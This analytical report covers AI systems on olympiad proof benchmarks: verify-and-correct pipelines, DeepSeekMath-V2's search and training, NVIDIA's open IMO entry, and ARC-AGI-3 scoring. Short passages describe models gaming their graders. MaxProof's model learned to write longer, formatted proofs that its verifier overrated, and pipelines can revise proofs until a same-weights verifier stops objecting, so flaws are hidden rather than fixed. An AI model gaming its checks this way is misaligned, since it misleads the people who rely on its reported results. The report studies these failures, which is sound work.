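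On the advanced proofs, Aletheia scored slightly above 90% and used less computation than the January version needed for its best result. A difference of a point or two on 30 problems means little, so the reduction in computation is the more interesting claim. On an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46%, while the January version reached about 38% with the most computation it was given. Giving Deep Think more computation didn't match Aletheia's results, so the advantage seems to come from how Aletheia organises the work.

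Google then ran Aletheia on 700 open questions from a database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four autonomously (about 0.6%). Google rated the novelty of three solutions as negligible and the fourth as only slightly higher. Without human intervention, Aletheia also wrote a paper on constants in arithmetic geometry that Google considered publishable. Google claimed no major advances. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia also solved six of the ten First Proof problems, the research questions that OpenAI's internal model attempted.

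These results came from a pipeline with a verifier and web access, so a subscriber using Deep Think in the Gemini app couldn't assume the same performance. The 90% score on the advanced proofs may not apply to the app either, because it comes from the high-compute end of a curve and the chart doesn't show how much computation the app provided.

### When subscribers got gold-level performance

As far as Google's announcements show, subscribers didn't get the gold-medal version in 2025. In December, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) described a new version as "building on" the variants that had won gold, and gave scores on other benchmarks but none on the IMO. A reader could easily take that description to mean that the new product performed at gold level, though Doshi didn't claim that.

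Google did make the claim two months later, when its *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced an upgrade that Ultra subscribers could use the same day and listed gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO among its results. Business Today's *Google upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think to tackle real-world scientific problems* (2026) covered the release on 13 February, about seven months after the exam.

The claim is plausible, since a model that can score 90% on the advanced proofs should manage the five easier problems of 2025, but it has less support than the original medal. Google gave no point total and named no outside graders, although in the same list it credited ARC Prize with verifying the model's ARC-AGI-2 score. The 2025 problems and their solutions had been public for months, so the model may have been trained on them. Google also didn't say whether the result came from the setting in the app or from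 a run with more computation.

From February 2026, subscribers therefore probably had access to gold-level performance on the 2025 exam, but from a newer model than the one that won the medal. By November 2026, the entry price of Google AI Ultra had fallen to $100 a month in the United States, and the plan included the new Gemini 4 Carbon (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

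## Public models in a verify-and-correct pipeline

OpenAI and Google earned their 2025 gold scores with models that outsiders couldn't test. Other researchers tried public models on the same exam, and the scores depended heavily on the procedure used. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 13 of 42 points under one procedure but solved five of the six problems under another, which two researchers published within days of the exam.

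### The best of 32 proofs

The lower score comes from MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems appear. Each of six public models wrote 32 proofs for every problem (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). The same model then judged its own proofs in a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons, each time keeping the one it judged better. Two human judges graded the winning proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. MathArena ran the procedure four times and averaged the scores.

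| Model | Points (of 42) | Share | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 16.0 | 38.1% | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 31.6% | $108 |
| o3 (high) | 7.0 | 16.7% | $56 |
| o4-mini (high) | 6.0 | 14.3% | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 11.9% | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | 6.9% | $15 |

The costs appear to cover one run through all six problems, since MathArena spent about $200 on GPT-5's four runs. Gemini's proofs would then cost about $18 per problem. No model reached the 19 points needed for bronze. No model scored on problem 6, and only Grok 4 scored on problem 2, where it earned a fraction of a point.

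These scores already reflect selection among multiple attempts. One judge looked through some of the proofs from before the tournaments and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without selection. If that estimate is right, the tournament roughly tripled Gemini's score. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the models were not simply picking the most polished text.

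Grok 4's score is less certain than the others. Many of its responses gave a final answer with no explanation, which earns almost no points in a proof contest. Later comparisons quote a MathArena score of 21.4%, or nine points, which probably comes from a different run.

### Six steps from draft to accepted proof

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used the same public model without web search, code or other tools. They replaced the tournament with a pipeline, a program that chains many model calls together:

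1. The model writes a solution. The prompt demands rigour and treats a correct answer with flawed reasoning as a failure. If the model can't finish, the prompt tells it to present the partial results it can prove.
2. The model reviews its own solution and tries to improve it.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks the solution line by line and writes a "bug report". It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a gap, it assumes that the step holds and checks the rest.
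4. The model reviews the bug report and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the solution, and the program returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to make it clearer.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The program starts this process from many different first drafts. For problem 3, Huang and Yang drew 20 drafts to get one rigorous solution.

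A best-of-N procedure can submit a correct proof only if a single attempt produced one, whereas this pipeline can also repair a flawed attempt. If a draft has the right idea but a mistake in its algebra, the verifier can identify the mistake and the next call can fix it.

In a later version of the paper, Huang and Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems when run in the pipeline. They compared this with the models' MathArena scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The comparison is a little weaker for GPT-5 because OpenAI released it after the problems and solutions had become public.

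### The 32,768-token limit

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning in one call. Huang and Yang found that it used nearly all of these in the first step, and they judged the limit too small for a typical IMO problem, since even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens to prove. Step 2 and each later correction give the model another 32,768 tokens to continue from what it has written.

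Unlike drawing more samples, the pipeline lets later calls start from a draft that earlier calls have already improved. MathArena's 32 proofs could use up to about 1.05 million reasoning tokens per problem, excluding the tournament. In the pipeline, a first draft, one improvement and ten rounds of verifying, reviewing and correcting also make 32 calls, with the same maximum. But MathArena's proofs could not build on one another, so each had to succeed within 32,768 tokens.

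Part of the pipeline's advantage may therefore come from getting around a token limit that Google set and could raise without changing the model's weights. o3-preview's attempts at ARC puzzles averaged about 56,000 tokens. A single Gemini call with ten times the limit might have solved some of these problems without a verifier, but neither test measured that.

The pipeline could also use far more computation in total than MathArena's test. Google's researchers later ran it with up to 30 rounds per attempt and 100 attempts per problem. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, estimate the most that this could cost, counting two calls per round:

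32,000 tokens × 2 calls × 30 rounds × 100 attempts × $10 per million tokens = $1,920 per problem

Most attempts stop well before the limit. Dang and colleagues put the cost of their own test at about $372 per problem, roughly 20 times what MathArena spent on Gemini. The rise from 31.6% to five solved problems therefore reflects both a better procedure and a much larger budget.

### Hints on two problems

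In the July 2025 version of the paper, Huang and Yang added a sentence to problem 1 suggesting induction, a standard way to prove a statement for all whole numbers. They added one to problem 2 suggesting analytic geometry, which turns a figure into equations. They acknowledged that these were hints but argued that the main effect was to save computation, because both techniques are so general that a larger system would assign an agent to try each anyway.

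MathArena's results suggest that the hints helped a lot. Without them, Gemini averaged 1.0 of 7 points on problem 1 and zero on problem 2, even after choosing from 32 proofs in each of four runs. With the hint, its first attempt at problem 2 was correct except for small calculation mistakes, which the verifier caught. Without those two problems, the July version shows three solved problems, or 21 points, which would have earned a bronze medal.

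The argument about saving computation is reasonable but incomplete. A program that tried ten general techniques on every problem would need about ten times as many attempts, which a large company could easily afford. But the program would also have to recognise which of the ten resulting proofs was correct. A person who suggests the right technique therefore does some of the verifier's work as well as some of the search.

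### The same pipeline on 30 other problems

Huang and Yang concluded that the public models already had latent capabilities that the right procedure could bring out, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of winning gold. Epoch AI took a similar view of Google's own medal. In the spring, it had noted that public models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of what they needed to solve several USAMO problems, and it saw Deep Think's later scores as realising that potential.

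The claim is correct in a limited sense. Apart from the hints, the program added only fixed prompts and more computation, so Gemini itself produced the mathematics in the finished proofs. But "capable of winning gold" suggests a more general ability than solving five problems on one exam, and the 2025 exam was unusually favourable to AI systems.

Luong and colleagues tested the pipeline more broadly on IMO-Bench. They ran the published code with the same token limit and describe no hints for individual problems. Human experts graded the proofs. On the 30 basic problems, the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.2% to 69.5%. On the 30 advanced ones, the score rose only from 17.6% to 24.8%, which is equivalent to about 10 points on a six-problem IMO paper. Converting the percentages back to points shows where the gain came from:

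| Advanced problems | One call | Pipeline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new problems (126 points) | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 6 altered IMO 2024 problems (42 points) | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 USAMO 2025 problems (42 points) | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| All 30 (210 points) | 37 | 52 | 15 |

Thirteen of the 15 extra points came from the 12 problems based on public contests. The other two came from the 18 previously unpublished problems, which were worth 126 points in total and took hundreds of dollars' worth of computation each.

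Luong and colleagues suspect that models with a pattern like this have overfitted to known contests. The new problems may also have been harder for Gemini in ways extra rounds could not overcome. The pipeline may also have stopped too soon. It ends its search when a proof passes five checks, so if the verifier accepts a wrong proof, it never makes a later attempt that might have been right.

There is good evidence that the pipeline often accepted flawed proofs. It returned no solution for two of the 30 problems, so for each of the other 28 a proof had passed all five checks. But 52 points can include at most seven perfect scores, so at least 21 of the 28 accepted proofs were flawed. Dang and colleagues describe most of the 28 as completely wrong.

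This counts against the general claim of latent capability, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this pipeline. To solve an Olympiad problem without outside help, a system has to produce a correct proof and recognise that it is correct. Gemini rarely did both on hard new problems.

### Why five checks were not enough

Five clean checks would be a strict standard if the checks were independent. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, 10% of them are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones.

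| | One check | Five independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted (of 100) | 90 | 59 |
| Wrong proofs accepted (of 900) | 90 | 0.009 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | 50% | 0.015% |

Although the verifier is right 90% of the time, half of the proofs accepted after one check are wrong, because there were nine times as many wrong proofs as correct ones to begin with. After five independent checks, almost no wrong proofs remain, but 41 of the 100 correct proofs fail at least one check.

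The calculation assumes that every wrong proof has the same 10% chance of passing each check. In practice, some wrong proofs are much more convincing than others. Suppose instead that 100 of the 900 wrong proofs contain a mistake the verifier usually misses, so they pass each check 90% of the time, and that it always catches the other 800. The average pass rate for wrong proofs is still 10%, and one check still leaves half of the accepted proofs wrong. But after five checks, 59 convincing wrong proofs and 59 correct ones remain, so half are still wrong.

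The results on IMO-Bench look much more like this second case. The pipeline had many chances to make a mistake, with up to 100 attempts of up to 30 rounds each. But even if each of those 3,000 rounds had been a fresh set of five independent checks, a 10% error rate would have let a wrong proof through on only about one problem in 30. At least 21 of the 30 ended with a flawed proof, so the verifier must have repeated the same mistakes on the same proofs.

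Huang and Yang had not measured the verifier's error rate, but they reported from long use that it seldom missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. Rerunning the verifier would work that well if its mistakes were random, but it has the same weights as the model that wrote the proof, so whatever led the model to make an error can also lead the verifier to accept it. The correction loop adds to the problem because the model keeps revising its proof until the verifier stops reporting errors, and some revisions may only make a mistake harder to detect instead of fixing it.

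When Dang and colleagues reran the pipeline, it accepted a "proof" for one advanced problem that included an explicit admission that it was incomplete. The text listed two partial results as proved and the final step as one the model had been unable to prove. They put this text through the same verifier 20 more times, and it passed six times. When they deleted the admission and changed nothing else, it passed none of 20 checks.

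The two prompts help to explain this. The solver has instructions to give an honest partial result if it can't finish, and the verifier has instructions to check whether every step is justified. A partial solution can pass that check, since its steps may all be justified even though it doesn't solve the problem. A sixth or seventh check with the same prompt would often repeat the error, but a separate check for whether the text answers the question would probably catch it.

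The rerun also shows how the number of attempts affects the errors. Dang and colleagues could afford only a few runs and analysed one in detail. In that run, 14 problems ended with a proof that earned full marks, one with the incomplete proof, which earned zero, and 15 with no accepted proof. The total was 98 of 210 points, or 47%, nearly twice the score experts gave in Google's test. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because Dang and colleagues used Google's automatic grader, which can miss errors that experts would find. But Google's researchers had also kept running attempts in parallel until something passed. This left only two problems without an answer but gave wrong proofs many more chances to be accepted.

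### Testing the doubtful step by itself

Dang and colleagues describe two ways a loop of solving and grading gets stuck. In a "cognitive plateau", the grader keeps listing flaws that the solver can't fix, and the score stops improving. In a "cognitive well", the loop settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader treat as basically correct. A grader that can't solve the problem itself has trouble telling a small slip from a missing step that is the whole difficulty of the problem.

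Their own pipeline starts with four solutions and a strict grader. If one solution gets full marks in three separate gradings, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the model picks up to three unproved statements that the best drafts depend on. The program removes each statement from the draft and gives it to fresh model calls as a new problem. Some try to prove it and others try to disprove it. The program saves whatever they establish and gives it to most of the solvers in the next round. One solver starts without this material, so that a bad idea can't influence every attempt.

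The functional equation that o3 answered with 5x shows how this could help. o3 assumed without proof that the function is a straight line. A grader reading the whole proof might overlook this because the rest of the algebra works and the final answer is right. If the program extracts the assumption, it has to prove separately that every function satisfying the equation is a straight line.

Extracted statements can also simplify a proof. In one geometry problem from IMO-Bench, the pipeline found and proved that three points lie on one line. This meant that three lines in the problem were the same line, which made the rest of the proof much easier.

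With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, this pipeline scored 87.6% on the advanced problems at an average cost of about $9 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than the model Google used to test Huang and Yang's pipeline, so the fairest comparison uses Gemini 2.5 Pro in both. With that model, the newer pipeline scored about 55% at about $41 per problem, while Huang and Yang's scored 24.8% at an estimated $372. Experts graded the 24.8% result. Dang and colleagues also had experts grade a full run of their pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they report that it still scored more than twice as high. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reached 61.9% on the same problems with a specialised model, and Dang and colleagues estimate that its search could cost about $3,000 per problem.

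They also tested whether the extra solving alone was enough. They removed the extracted statements and let the rest of the pipeline use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as much as the full version needed on its hardest problem. This reduced version scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full version. This is the best evidence that the procedure itself helped, since both versions had the same weights and the reduced one had a generous token budget.

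Their evidence for why it helped is weaker. They repeated 73 attempts to settle an extracted statement, this time with earlier solution drafts in the prompt. The model succeeded in 30 attempts without the drafts and 25 with them. Dang and colleagues emphasise that 20 of the 30 earlier successes failed once the drafts were included, but the totals imply that 15 of the 43 earlier failures succeeded. If the drafts had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about half the time. The drafts may well mislead the model, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

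Part of the improvement probably comes from a stricter grader. In Google's collection of 1,000 graded proofs, the new grader gave six or seven points to 17.2% of the proofs that human experts had given five or fewer. Google's automatic grader gave those scores to 31.7%, even with a reference solution to consult. The new grader also marked down 26.1% of the good proofs, compared with 6.2% for Google's. In a pipeline, rejecting a good proof usually just adds another round, but accepting a bad one can end the search. A variant that matched human marks more closely seemed to work worse inside the pipeline. Even the strict grader isn't enough by itself, because if 10% of proofs were correct, about two-thirds of those it gave six or seven points in a single check would still be wrong.

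### One call and the pipeline with the same weights

The pipeline also worked with models from other companies. Dang and colleagues compared a single call with the full pipeline on the advanced problems, using the same model for every role:

| Model | One call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 66.7% |

The configuration alone accounts for a 62-point difference for Claude Opus 4.6, a public model from Anthropic. On these problems, the claim of latent capability has much stronger support than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier pipeline. The program didn't tell Claude which technique to use, and Claude had to judge its own proofs. Still, a customer who sent Claude one of these problems in a single request would have got a correct proof only about a quarter of the time.

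An automatic grader produced all four of these scores, and apparently also the 87.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human experts graded only one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, and Dang and colleagues found those marks consistent with the automatic ones. The description of the Claude and DeepSeek results also refers to problems whose grading was complete "at the time of writing", so the pipeline scores may not cover all 30 problems.

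Errors by the automatic grader could move these scores by several points or more. Luong and colleagues, who built the grader, warn that it tends to mark too generously and sometimes misses serious logical errors, so they recommend using it alongside human checking. Its measured error rates imply little inflation near the top of the scale, though. If it passes 31.7% of bad proofs and fails 6.2% of good ones, a set in which 90% of the proofs are good would score about 88%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Those rates may not apply to proofs that a pipeline has revised to satisfy a similar grader. This risk is somewhat smaller for Claude because the automatic grader uses Gemini, so the solver and the grader are less likely to miss the same errors.

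Chance also affects a score on 30 problems. Dang and colleagues ran their pipeline ten times with Gemini 3.0 Flash, their cheapest model, and got a 95% confidence interval of 49.1% to 56.1% for the average score. This implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about five points. When they varied the number of solvers and rounds, scores ranged from 47.6% to 60.5% without a clear trend, so the data don't show that more solvers or rounds would have helped. This variation is too small to explain Claude's 62-point gain.

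Two larger benchmarks support the result. On ProofBench, a separate set of 145 contest problems, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 80.3% in the pipeline, while the stronger Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7% without it. On Google's 400 short-answer problems, Flash scored 91.3% in the pipeline and Pro scored 83.2% without it. The short-answer run cost about $1,000, or $2.50 per problem.

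## DeepSeekMath-V2: a gold-level search published in full

Huang and Yang published their pipeline, but Google did not release the weights of the Gemini model it ran on. In November 2025 DeepSeek released a gold-level system with both the pipeline and the weights public. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, and a search that calls the model thousands of times per problem. DeepSeek put the weights online under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run and modify them. Anyone who can pay for the compute can therefore use the configuration that produced the high-compute score.

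### Training a model to find its own mistakes

The search needs a verifier that reliably finds mistakes. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verifier for matching the mathematicians:

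reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it describes a mistake that isn't there, and such a report would be useless to a model trying to repair the proof. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported mistakes are real and justify the score, and made the verifier's reward depend partly on that judgement. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate.

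The proof generator had a similar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores highly if its score agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. If the model writes a worthless proof, it receives no reward for claiming full marks, but up to 0.24 if it gives the proof 0 and explains the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The model therefore gets more reward for reporting a flaw than for hiding it, and much more for solving the problem.

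As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label a proof, DeepSeek generated many analyses of it and had the meta-verifier confirm any flaws they reported. A proof with no confirmed flaw got the top label. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with expert judgements. But a flawed proof also gets the top label if every analysis misses its mistakes, so this training can't teach the verifier to notice them.

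A weak verifier can damage this kind of training. *MaxProof*, from MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, describes an earlier attempt with a simpler verifier. During training, the share of proofs that the verifier rated highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The model also began writing proofs nearly three times as long, with standard headings, because it had learned what the verifier rated highly.

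### How the search works

DeepSeek's search uses only the final generator, so the same weights write and check every proof:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and checks each one 64 times.
2. The program ranks the proofs by average score and keeps the best 64.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of the written checks, chosen at random but with priority for those that report a flaw.
4. For each of the 512 pairs, the model writes a new proof that tries to fix the reported flaws. The new proofs join the pool.
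5. The program repeats the ranking and rewriting for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Huang and Yang's pipeline repeatedly corrects one draft per attempt. DeepSeek's program instead compares drafts in a shared pool, so it can drop a poor idea and write several revisions of a better one.

Requiring 64 clean checks catches flaws that the model rarely notices. If each check independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the proof has a 77% chance of passing five checks but only a 4% chance of passing 64. The rule can also reject correct proofs. A correct proof that passes each check 95% of the time has the same 4% chance of passing all 64, and at 99% the chance is still only 53%. A proof with a flaw that the model never notices will pass any number of checks, as happened in the Gemini pipeline.

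### Half a million calls or 64,000

Shao and colleagues don't state the total number of model calls, but their description gives an upper limit. If every new proof gets 64 checks, as the stopping rule implies, each proof takes 65 calls:

First round: 64 × 65 = 4,160 calls

Each later round: 512 × 65 = 33,280 calls

Sixteen rounds: 4,160 + (15 × 33,280) = 503,360 calls

If the 16 rounds don't include the first one, the maximum is 536,640.

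Dang and colleagues calculated a much lower limit. They multiplied 16 rounds by 64 proofs by 64 checks to get 65,536 calls. At up to 128,000 tokens per call, that is about 8.4 billion tokens, or over $3,000 per problem at the price of DeepSeek-V3.2, a similar model. But they counted only 64 new proofs per round, while pairing each of 64 proofs with eight checks produces 512 new proofs. At the same price and token limit, 503,360 calls would use about 64 billion tokens and cost roughly $23,000.

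*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, lists the default settings in DeepSeek's public code as 128 starting proofs, 64 checks per proof, the best 32 proofs kept with four revisions each, and eight rounds. These settings allow 8 × 128 × 65 = 66,560 calls, close to the estimate by Dang and colleagues. But they differ from the settings in DeepSeek's paper, so they don't show how many checks the revised proofs got in the runs that produced its scores. The $3,000 limit is therefore about right for someone using the default settings, but probably too low for the search DeepSeek's paper describes.

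Actual use should be well below either limit. Most calls will end before 128,000 tokens, and a problem solved in the first round takes no more than 4,160 calls, under 1% of the maximum. The program can also stop checking a bad proof early. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), another NVIDIA report, used the default numbers in some tests but stopped checking a proof once eight checks had found fault with it. DeepSeek's paper makes the method public but gives no token totals for its own runs, so how much compute they used is unknown.

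### Results with and without the search

| Test | Score with the full search |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 83.3% (35 of 42 points) |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |
| IMO-Bench, basic proofs | 99.0% |
| IMO-Bench, advanced proofs | 61.9% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO problems, the same number as the OpenAI and Google models. The best human score that year on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, was 90. The IMO-Bench figures appear in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

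DeepSeek's own mathematical experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. On IMO-Bench they followed Google's grading guidelines, but Google's graders had marked the competing systems. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 130 of 210 points on the advanced proofs, and Deep Think (IMO Gold) scored 138. A small difference in strictness between the two groups of graders could close or widen that gap.

The contest problems had also been public for months by November 2025, and those from the Putnam and the Chinese olympiad for about a year. DeepSeek collected its training problems from a website that hosts recent contests, and didn't mention excluding the test exams when it described that collection. The 61.9% is better evidence of general ability because 18 of the 30 advanced problems were new.

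DeepSeekMath-V2 is less impressive without the search. It scored 60.6% on ProofBench and 75.8% on Google's short-answer problems, six or seven points below Gemini 3 Pro on each, apparently in single attempts. Dang and colleagues reproduce these scores from a separate project, QED-Nano.

In DeepSeek's own single-attempt test on 91 easier problems, at the level of a Chinese national high school league, its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. The comparison favours DeepSeek because its verifier did the grading, and only its model had been trained to score well with that verifier.

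Shao and colleagues also tested a procedure between a single attempt and the full search. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the model wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it up to seven times. They ran 32 of these sequences per problem. The average final proof improved substantially as they allowed more revisions, and the proof the model scored highest was considerably better than the average. The model could often identify a proof as incomplete but reached its 128,000-token limit before repairing it. Some of the gain therefore came from the extra tokens, as it did for Gemini, which had a smaller limit.

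The same verifier graded this test, so the gains partly measure how well the model learned to satisfy that verifier. Moshkov and colleagues ran one of their NVIDIA models in a DeepSeek-style search on 30 problems and used outside graders, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to mark the results. Proofs that the search had accepted earned 47 of 210 points after the first round and 152 after the eighth.

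### What outsiders can do with it

Anyone with enough hardware can repeat DeepSeekMath-V2's search on the same problems, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's and Google's 2025 gold-medal runs. They can also try the search on new problems, count the tokens it uses, or measure how much the score falls with eight starting proofs instead of 64. They could even change only one part, such as the verifier.

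No outside group appears to have published a full rerun with the original weights, and the hardware required is a serious obstacle to doing so. SGLang's *DeepSeek Math V2*, a guide to running the model, lists about 671 billion weights and recommends processors with at least 183 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model needs at least four such processors just to hold its weights. Dang and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, called the cost of such searches prohibitive and quoted DeepSeek's score instead of rerunning the system.

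It would be especially useful to run DeepSeekMath-V2 in the cheaper pipeline of Dang and colleagues, but nobody seems to have published that test. The general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 66.7% in that pipeline by automatic grading, slightly above DeepSeekMath-V2's 61.9%. If DeepSeekMath-V2 scored far above 66.7% there, its specialised training would clearly be valuable. If it scored about the same, most of DeepSeek's result could come from the search.

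### Smaller models and smaller searches

Other developers have mostly used DeepSeek's work to build new systems, but DeepSeek did so first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that V3.2-Speciale, a general-purpose model, scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO, and points to the DeepSeekMath-V2 repository for the inference code.

Yang and colleagues then reported the same 35 points for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. V3.2-Speciale has 671 billion and uses 37 billion, so the NVIDIA model needs roughly one-twelfth of the computation per token. However, Nemotron-Cascade 2 didn't reach this level independently, because V3.2-Speciale had written the roughly 816,000 examples of proofs and proof checks in its training data. A former IMO gold medallist who co-wrote the report graded most of Nemotron-Cascade 2's IMO solutions. A language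 model graded problem 2, because the solution had too much algebra for a person to check easily.

MiniMax says its M3 model also passed the gold threshold on the 2025 IMO, with a much smaller search. A typical run starts with 32 proofs and checks each four times. In each round, the program picks four promising proofs, and the model writes a local repair and a complete rewrite of each. The search stops early only when two different proofs have passed all their checks, so a single wrongly accepted proof can't end it early. The program then compares the best proofs in pairs to choose one.

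*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) claims that a model called SU-01 reaches a similar level using a loop based on Huang and Yang's.

The published settings imply very different maximum numbers of calls per problem. These totals include writing and checking proofs but exclude summaries and the final choice between candidates:

| Search | Starting proofs | New proofs per later round | Checks per proof | Maximum calls |
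|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2, as described | 64 | 512 | 64 | 503,360 |
| DeepSeek's code, default settings | 128 | 128 | 64 | 66,560 |
| NVIDIA's 2026 IMO entry | 384 | 192 | 16 | 29,376 |
| MiniMax's M3 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 560 |

M3's limit is about 900 times lower than DeepSeek's. M3 is newer and may have needed fewer calls, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek's model needed all of its calls. M3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 also came out long after the 2025 problems and solutions, so their training data could include both.

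### An open entry at the 2026 Olympiad

NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 IMO avoids that problem. Moshkov and colleagues based it on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a public model with 550 billion weights. Official IMO graders marked the proofs and gave them 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff. The system used no tools or internet access. NVIDIA released the specially trained weights, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs.

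The search follows DeepSeek's design but uses the public model and two versions with extra training to write proofs. In tests on 30 other problems, 256 first-round proofs per problem from one trained version scored 139 of 210 points. Replacing half of them with 64 proofs from the other trained version, which solved problems the first kept missing, raised the score to 159 for about the same number of tokens.

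NVIDIA also reported that its competition run used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 hours of processor time on the six problems. That averages 385 million tokens per problem, less than a twentieth of the 8.4 billion that Dang and colleagues calculated as DeepSeek's limit. The system produced its winning proof of problem 1 after 5.6 million tokens, but problem 2 took 227 million. It used more than half of its tokens on problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each.

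Two of the trained versions each checked every proof eight times, and the system submitted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. On 300 proofs from the development tests, judging by the outside models' marks, this rule accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones. When Moshkov and colleagues lowered the requirement to 14 of 16, the rule accepted 17% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59% of the correct ones. They kept the strict rule because accepting an incorrect proof is a worse mistake than rejecting a correct one.

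Even so, the system's own checks scored its IMO answers at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The outside models' estimate was almost the same, and both sets of scores were too high on problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline, and the system found a better proof for problem 6 more than eight hours after starting on it. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave that proof four of seven points. The improvement took another 610 million tokens, more than twice as many as the system had used to find its four fully correct proofs combined.

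## One model, two test harnesses: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The systems in the earlier cases reached their highest scores by using more computation on each problem. In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The scores differ because ARC Prize used a different harness for each. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 with the first harness and 99.9% at about $19,000 with the second.

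### How the games are scored

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of the earlier versions with small turn-based games. On each turn, the player makes a named move or picks a point on a 64-by-64 grid. There are no instructions, so the player must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, but every leading model it tested scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

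The score depends on how few actions the model needs to complete each level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score, but it adds to the cost.

A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would also score 62.7%, so Astra's score doesn't measure the share of games it finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, even though people can solve every game.

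ARC Prize has described the human baseline in two ways. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, but in the September post it is the median player among those who completed the level, which is easier to beat. If ARC Prize also changed the baseline it uses for scoring, Astra's scores are slightly inflated compared with those from March. Such a change wouldn't affect the comparison between the two harnesses.

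### Twelve runs of Astra

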